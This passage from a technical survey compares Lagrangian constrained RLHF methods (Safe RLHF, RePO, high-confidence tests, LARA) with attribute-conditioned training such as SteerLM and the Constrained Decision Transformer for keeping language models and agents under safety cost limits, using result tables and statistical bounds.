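The penalty weight never decreases. In theory, a weight that could grow without bound would enforce the limit on every response. Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable, so in practice the method discourages unsafe responses but does not rule them out.

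The comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF used two starting models. The first three results are scores from the cost and reward models used in training. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe was measured mostly on other prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses with cost of 0 or less | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – | 23.7% |
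| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT | 7.51 | 41.6% | – | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's result on Llama clearly shows safety compensation, since the average cost was far below 0 but 23% of responses had costs above 0. RePO did better on every measure, though some of its advantage may come from greater caution overall, since its average costs were also lower. The difference in the share of safe responses was 5.5 points on Alpaca-7B, where the average costs were closer, and 14.7 points on Llama. Training Safe RLHF with a stricter limit on average cost would show how much RePO's new penalty adds.

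The two kinds of limit can also favour different models. In the three-response example, removing only the abusive response leaves a mean toxicity of 0.179, above the limit of 0.15. The model that satisfies the limit on the mean still writes the abusive response 0.8% of the time. Which model is better depends on whether a single severe failure is worse than many mild ones.

### Testing the limit on new prompts

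A model may meet its limit on the training prompts and miss it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set aside some prompts for a test after training. With $m$ test responses, an average cost $\bar C$ and a standard deviation $s$, the model passes if

$$\bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta,\, m-1} \le b.$$

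The second term is a margin for chance, based on Student's $t$ distribution, and $\delta$ is the risk the developer accepts of wrongly passing a model. If the limit is 0, the standard deviation is 10, there are 4,000 responses and $\delta$ is 0.1, the margin is about 0.2. A model with an average of −0.5 then passes, but one with an average of −0.1 fails even though it is below the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer has to decide what to do, such as keeping the original model.

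The Lagrangian stage trains against a stricter constraint, which adds a similar but larger margin to the measured cost, to make passing the final test more likely. The guarantee depends only on that test, so it would hold even if the multiplier had oscillated during training.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\delta = 0.1$, and no run returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. But every candidate passed its test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

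A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF at five limits on Llama 3.2 3B.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| High-confidence method | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Each entry is a single run, so the entries are weak evidence about how often either method fails, but they do show that setting a limit in Lagrangian training doesn't ensure the finished model meets it. The developer has to measure the average cost after training, and the high-confidence method makes that measurement a condition of accepting the model.

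The guarantee has three limits. It covers the average cost, so it allows safety compensation. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which attackers will try to violate. And it depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs only on pairwise comparisons, without the safety labels in Dai and colleagues' loss, so the data didn't determine where 0 falls on the scale. Their test can show with high confidence that the average score is below 0, but not that 0 separates safe from unsafe responses.

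### When the cost model is wrong

Every method in this section that enforces a limit applies it to a measured or estimated cost. If the cost model gives harmful responses low scores, those responses don't raise the multiplier. If it gives harmless responses high scores, the limit makes the language model refuse or avoid useful answers.

Pandit and colleagues argue that Dai and colleagues' loss makes the second kind of error more likely. Five responses to a prompt have five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons. When two responses are both safe, a comparison still pushes up the score of the less safe one, and enough of these comparisons can raise it above 0 even though the response is labelled safe. They also found that the cost model reacts to sensitive words. It gave a positive score to a response that said a lock can't realistically be picked without a lockpick and advised the user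 to call a locksmith.

The older cost model was replaced with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and both models were tested on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF. The older model passed only 94 responses, of which human experts judged 86 safe. The new one passed 786, of which the experts judged 714 safe. The older model had therefore rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. When a model passed a response, the experts agreed about equally often, 91.5% of the time for the older model and 90.8% for the new one, suggesting that the older model's main fault was excessive caution.

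This contradicts an earlier result from Dai and colleagues, who found that using a safety classifier's scores as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using the cost model trained on both comparisons and labels. A comparison shows which of two unsafe responses is worse, and that information can guide a model that can't yet write a safe one. The classifiers also had different training data, so neither result shows which loss is better.

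In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, the new cost model rated 106 of their model's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But that cost model had also been used to train their model. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so these comparisons don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

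Constraints can also reduce the damage from an imperfect reward model. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models, each of which stops tracking human judgement once its score gets too high. It uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each score within the range where it is still informative. Developers can find that range, or the threshold for a cost model, only by checking the scores against a more trusted evaluation.

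## Conditioning and Lagrangian fine-tuning compared

A Lagrangian method searches for a model that meets a stated limit $b$, which influences every update through the multiplier. Attribute-conditioned SFT never uses $b$. It produces a model whose average cost depends on the setting $a$,

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a)}\left[C(y,x)\right],$$

and the developer learns the values of $f$ only by generating responses and scoring them. To keep the model under a limit, the developer then has to find a setting with $f(a) \le b$.

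A conditioned model may have no setting that meets a given toxicity limit. In Dong and colleagues' test, SteerLM's toxicity score averaged 0.063 at its lowest toxicity setting, so none of the settings they tried would have met a limit of 0.05. Constrained training can go lower in principle, because the model keeps generating new responses under a rising penalty.

In practice, Lagrangian fine-tuning doesn't always meet its cost limit. Safe RLHF failed to meet two of the five limits that Chittepu and colleagues set, and they point out that no one can reliably predict whether it will meet a given limit with a given amount of data. Developers therefore have to test both kinds of model after training. The Lagrangian model has at least been trained to meet the limit, while the conditioned model lets developers choose from several levels of cost.

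### A test on language models, without labels

Very few papers directly compare conditioning with constrained reinforcement learning. The papers on Quark, SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context compare conditioning with PPO, DPO or weighted-sum reinforcement learning, none of which enforces a limit on a cost. The papers on Safe RLHF and its successors mostly compare constrained methods with each other. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares Safe RLHF with a model that users can adjust after training, but the adjustment changes the model's parameters and involves no label.

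They use DPO to train four models from the same SFT model. Two learn to prefer the more helpful or the more harmless response in each pair, and the other two learn the opposite preferences. Subtracting the parameters of opposite models gives a preference vector for each property:

$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}, \qquad \phi_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}+} - \theta_{\text{safe}-}.$$

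The developer then adds the vectors to the SFT model in any proportion:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}.$$

Changing $\eta$ takes seconds and requires no further training. The table compares the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with both values of $\eta$ set to 1. The scores in the first two rows come from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, with the cost negated so that higher is safer.

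| Measure | Safe RLHF | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Harmlessness score | 5.44 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o rating for helpfulness | 5.94 | 6.09 |
| GPT-4o rating for harmlessness | 8.44 | 8.04 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 21.2% | 10.1% |
| Training time on eight GPUs | 19 hours | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave a more helpful and less cautious model than Safe RLHF. People who ranked responses from four methods also found it more helpful, with a win rate of 78% compared with 32% for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, at 55% compared with 52%. The two models mainly differ in how they trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and a Safe RLHF run with a looser limit might have been more helpful too.

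The experiment provides little evidence about keeping to a limit. Both models had average costs below 0, so both would have met a limit of 0 on that cost model's scale. But Liang and colleagues did not set a limit for the adjustable model and search for values of $\eta$ that met it. They varied each $\eta$ from −1 to 1 and found that helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly, which would make such a search easier.

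### The closest direct test, from robot control

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares conditioning on a cost budget with Lagrangian methods on the same data. Simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots earn reward for running fast or circling, and incur a cost whenever they leave a safe area or break a speed limit. All the methods learn offline, using only recorded episodes.

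The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) adds a cost budget to the Decision Transformer's input. At each step, the input contains the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. If the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4, the next input contains a budget of 6.

A user can easily ask for an impossible combination of reward and cost. Suppose the best recorded episode with a cost of 10 or less earned a reward of 80, and a user requests a reward of 95 with a cost of 10. The agent could stay within the cost limit or pursue the higher reward. Liu and colleagues add a copy of the episode that earned 80 to the training data, with the label "reward 95, cost 10". From many such copies, the agent learns to give up reward when the two requests conflict. CDT also samples its actions from a probability distribution instead of outputting a single predicted action.

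The Lagrangian baselines, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, add a multiplier to two offline reinforcement learning methods that keep the agent's actions close to those in the data. In the table, a reward of 100 matches the best episode in the dataset. Costs are divided by the limit, so a value above 1 means the agent exceeded the limit. Each result averages 20 episodes for each of three seeds.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
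|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost label | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |

CDT beat both Lagrangian methods on cost and on average reward. However, the Decision Transformer with only a cost label, which is the version most like SteerLM or Rewards-in-Context, exceeded the cost limit on every task. One task, with a cost of 11.8, accounts for much of its high average, but its costs on the other four still ranged from 1.3 to 4.4. To stay within the limit, CDT needed both the relabelled copies and the random actions, since removing the randomness raised its average cost to 4.55.

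Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 38 tasks, with three limits per task, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This is not an independent replication, because the same team developed CDT. In these results, a reward of 1 is the best in the data.

| Group of tasks | CDT: reward, cost | BCQ-Lag: reward, cost | Safe episodes only: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
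| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.52, 0.82 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9 tasks) | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.54, 2.05 | 0.18, 0.58 |

CDT kept its advantage over BCQ-Lag but no longer stayed within the cost limit on every task. On the 29 tasks outside the driving group, CDT's average cost exceeded the limit on 15, compared with 22 for BCQ-Lag and 6 for imitating only safe episodes. These figures average over three limits, so a task can count as safe even if the agent exceeded one of them. Liu and colleagues note that CDT struggles with complex tasks in highly random environments, where lucky episodes make return conditioning unreliable. Imitating only safe episodes was the more reliable way to stay under a limit, but it earned less reward and requires a new model for each limit.

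Later papers use the same benchmark. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) compares both methods on it and likewise reports that BCQ-Lag is not consistently safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) includes both methods among its baselines.

The failure of the Lagrangian methods probably transfers poorly to language models. An offline method has to estimate the cost of its new behaviour from other policies' episodes. A constant error in the reward estimate doesn't change which action is best, but the same error in the cost estimate matters because the algorithm compares the cost with a fixed limit. If the estimate is slightly too low, the multiplier stays small and the agent exceeds the limit. Safe RLHF avoids much of this problem by generating new responses and scoring them directly with the cost model. Liu and colleagues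 say that constrained training works well when the agent can collect new data, and they used an online Lagrangian method to produce the episodes for CDT.

CDT also receives an updated budget after every step, so it can choose safer actions once it has used most of that budget. A language model lacks this advantage because a cost model normally scores only complete responses, when it is too late to correct them.

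The problem of conflicting requests carries over to language models. There may be no answer to a dangerous question that fits a label such as "helpfulness 4, toxicity 0", and ordinary SFT doesn't teach the model which target to give up. Developers could copy CDT's remedy by taking the most helpful response under the harm limit for each prompt and adding copies of it to the training data with higher helpfulness labels. The robot experiments give a reason to try this, but they can't show how well it would work on text.

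### Stability of training

Training on labelled examples should be more stable than Lagrangian training, because the data are fixed and there is no multiplier to overshoot. This is an inference from how the methods work. Testing it would take several runs of each method on the same data with different random seeds, and the papers on Quark and SteerLM don't report enough runs to show how stable even their own methods are.

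Liang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They built preference vectors from DPO models and from PPO models, using three seeds for each, and measured how closely the vectors from different seeds aligned, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relationship. The DPO vectors scored 0.999 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the PPO vectors scored 0.26 and 0.21 respectively.

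Subtraction probably exaggerates this difference. The parameter changes of the individual PPO models had similarities of 0.87 to 0.93, and subtracting one model from another removes what they have in common, so noise makes up more of what remains. Models with different parameters can also behave alike. The result suggests that PPO varies more from run to run than training on fixed data, but these PPO runs had no cost limit, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a Lagrange multiplier.

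Results also varied with the base model. Safe RLHF's helpfulness score was 1.58 on Llama 3.1 8B but −3.69 on Mistral 7B, while preference vectors scored 2.00 and 1.34. Rewarded soups, which also used PPO but had no Lagrange multiplier, fell from 1.81 to −1.81, so PPO probably explains part of Safe RLHF's drop.

Constrained training can give repeatable results with an algorithm other than PPO. Chittepu and colleagues, who describe PPO as highly sensitive to its hyperparameters, replaced it with a version of REINFORCE that compares two responses to the same prompt. All 30 of their runs on a small model met the limit. Conditioned training can also be unstable. Luo and colleagues found that praise for concision made their model's answers shorter from round to round.

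### Models and computation

Attribute-conditioned SFT trains one model at a time. The scoring model can label the data beforehand, so it doesn't have to stay in memory. PPO typically uses four models at once during training: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Safe RLHF adds at least a cost model.

The measured reductions in computation come from comparisons with unconstrained reinforcement learning. The HelpSteer version of SteerLM used about a fifth as many GPU-hours as RLHF, and Rewards-in-Context with two rounds of new data used about half as many as a single fixed-weight PPO run. A Lagrangian run should take at least as much computation as an ordinary PPO run of the same length, so conditioning would probably use less computation than Safe RLHF by a similar margin.

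However, the saving depends on the algorithm used to enforce the constraint. In Liang and colleagues' test, the adjustable model took 4 hours and Safe RLHF took 19, but a DPO method with one fixed trade-off took 1 hour. The speed therefore came from DPO, and making the model adjustable added time. Du and colleagues' constrained version of DPO would also narrow the gap. In the robot experiments, conditioning used heavier hardware than the Lagrangian methods, which ran on ordinary processors while Liu and colleagues trained CDT on A100 GPUs.

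### Changing the limit after training

A Lagrangian model is trained for one limit, so a developer who wants a stricter limit has to train again or continue training the existing model. According to Liu and colleagues, changing the limit frequently during a run can also make the multiplier unstable.

With a conditioned model, the developer changes the label and measures the result. Liu and colleagues gave CDT a range of cost budgets without retraining it. The measured cost rose with the budget and stayed below it, then levelled off when the budget exceeded the highest cost in the data. A simpler model that imitated episodes labelled with their total cost also followed the budget within the range of the data. Beyond that range, its cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on the others.

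This is good evidence that one model can be adjusted to meet different limits, at least in robot control. The evidence is weaker for language models, because SteerLM's toxicity changed only slightly across its whole range of settings.

### Choosing a setting with a statistical guarantee

Chittepu and colleagues test a finished model on held-out prompts, and their test doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. A developer can therefore run a similar test on each setting of a conditioned model and choose one whose upper confidence bound is below the limit.

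Suppose a model has four settings, from 0 (most cautious) to 3 (most permissive), and the developer wants at most 5% of responses to be harmful. The developer sets aside 2,000 prompts, generates one response to each prompt at every setting, and has a judge mark each response as harmful or not. If $k$ of the $m$ responses are harmful, the upper bound $u$ is the rate that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(m, u) \le k\big) = \delta.$$

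If the true rate were above $u$, the probability of a count of $k$ or lower would be below $\delta$. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Setting | Harmful responses | Measured rate | Upper bound, $\delta = 5\%$ | Upper bound, $\delta = 1.25\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 80 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 140 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.4% |

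Testing four settings gives four chances to pass an unsafe one by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the accepted risk of 5% by four, which gives the last column. Setting 2 then fails even though its measured rate is below the limit, so the developer chooses setting 1. With 2,500 prompts and the same measured rate, setting 2 would barely pass.

The developer can do better by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The developer starts with the most cautious setting, uses the full 5% risk for each test, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, settings 0, 1 and 2 pass and setting 3 fails, so the developer can use setting 2. This works best when harm rises steadily with the setting, because one early failure ends the search.

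If a Lagrangian model fails its test, the developer has to retrain it or fall back on another model. A conditioned model may have another setting that passes. Checking all four settings takes 8,000 responses, which is usually far less work than another training run. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a related procedure for offline control. The procedure certifies a selection of training data where possible, and otherwise returns a conservative selection and reports that it is uncertified.

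The guarantee fails when the prompts change. Suppose 10% of the test prompts ask for something dangerous, and at setting 2 the model gives harmful answers to 31% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall harm rate is 4%. If dangerous requests rise to 20% after release, the same model at the same setting has a harm rate of 7%. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may also rephrase requests to avoid detection, which could raise the harm rate on the dangerous prompts.

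The test also has to stay separate from training. If a developer keeps adjusting the model and retesting it on the same prompts until it passes, the 5% risk no longer applies.

### Combining labels and multipliers

CDT's training data suggest one way to combine the approaches. A developer could run constrained training at several limits, label the responses from every run with their measured costs, and train one conditioned model on all of them. The constrained runs would supply low-cost responses that an ordinary dataset might lack. Repeating constrained training gives up conditioning's saving in computation, so this makes sense only if users need many different limits.

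*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier without training the language model. Its method, LARA, still needs a reward model and a cost model. LARA samples several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts, scores them, and looks for the multiplier that would bring the average cost to the limit. This is the same one-dimensional search that Huang and colleagues run before training a model, with the sampled responses to each prompt weighted in proportion to $\exp((R - \lambda C)/\beta)$. At inference, LARA samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. If the limit changes, the developer can repeat the search with the stored scores.

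Chittepu and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the multiplier corresponds exactly to the expected-cost limit for best-of-$N$ selection. They describe the match as only approximate for methods that steer each token. In the example with mild, rude and abusive responses, all three are equally helpful, so every positive multiplier gives the same ranking. With $N = 4$, mean toxicity is therefore about 0.102 for any positive multiplier, not the requested 0.15. Picking one of the samples at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights above, would approach the intended distribution as $N$ grows.

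The match was good in the main experiments. On Llama 3.2 3B, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit on test prompts, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness. Qwen2.5 3B showed the same pattern. These tests are better evidence than the theoretical bound on the error in the multiplier, which is very loose. Reducing the bound's sampling-error term to 0.1 requires more than 200 million responses per prompt when rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the multiplier is at most 1.

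Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,024 test prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-$N$ with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a constrained relative of DPO, and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the multiplier. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't separate the two properties well. Alternatively, the multiplier may produce some score improvements that other judges can't detect.

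LARA moves computation from training to inference, since every answer requires generating $N$ responses and computing two scores for each. It also depends on the calibration prompts resembling real users' prompts. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the search on random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher multipliers, though they don't analyse how much protection this gives.

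LARA needs only a model to sample from, so it could run on a conditioned model. Best-of-$N$ selection can't return a safe answer if none of the samples is safe, and a cautious setting would make safe samples more common. LARA could then select the most useful of them. Chittepu and colleagues used ordinary SFT models, so their results don't show how much conditioning would add. The developer would have to repeat the calibration for each setting, because the setting changes the responses used to estimate the multiplier.
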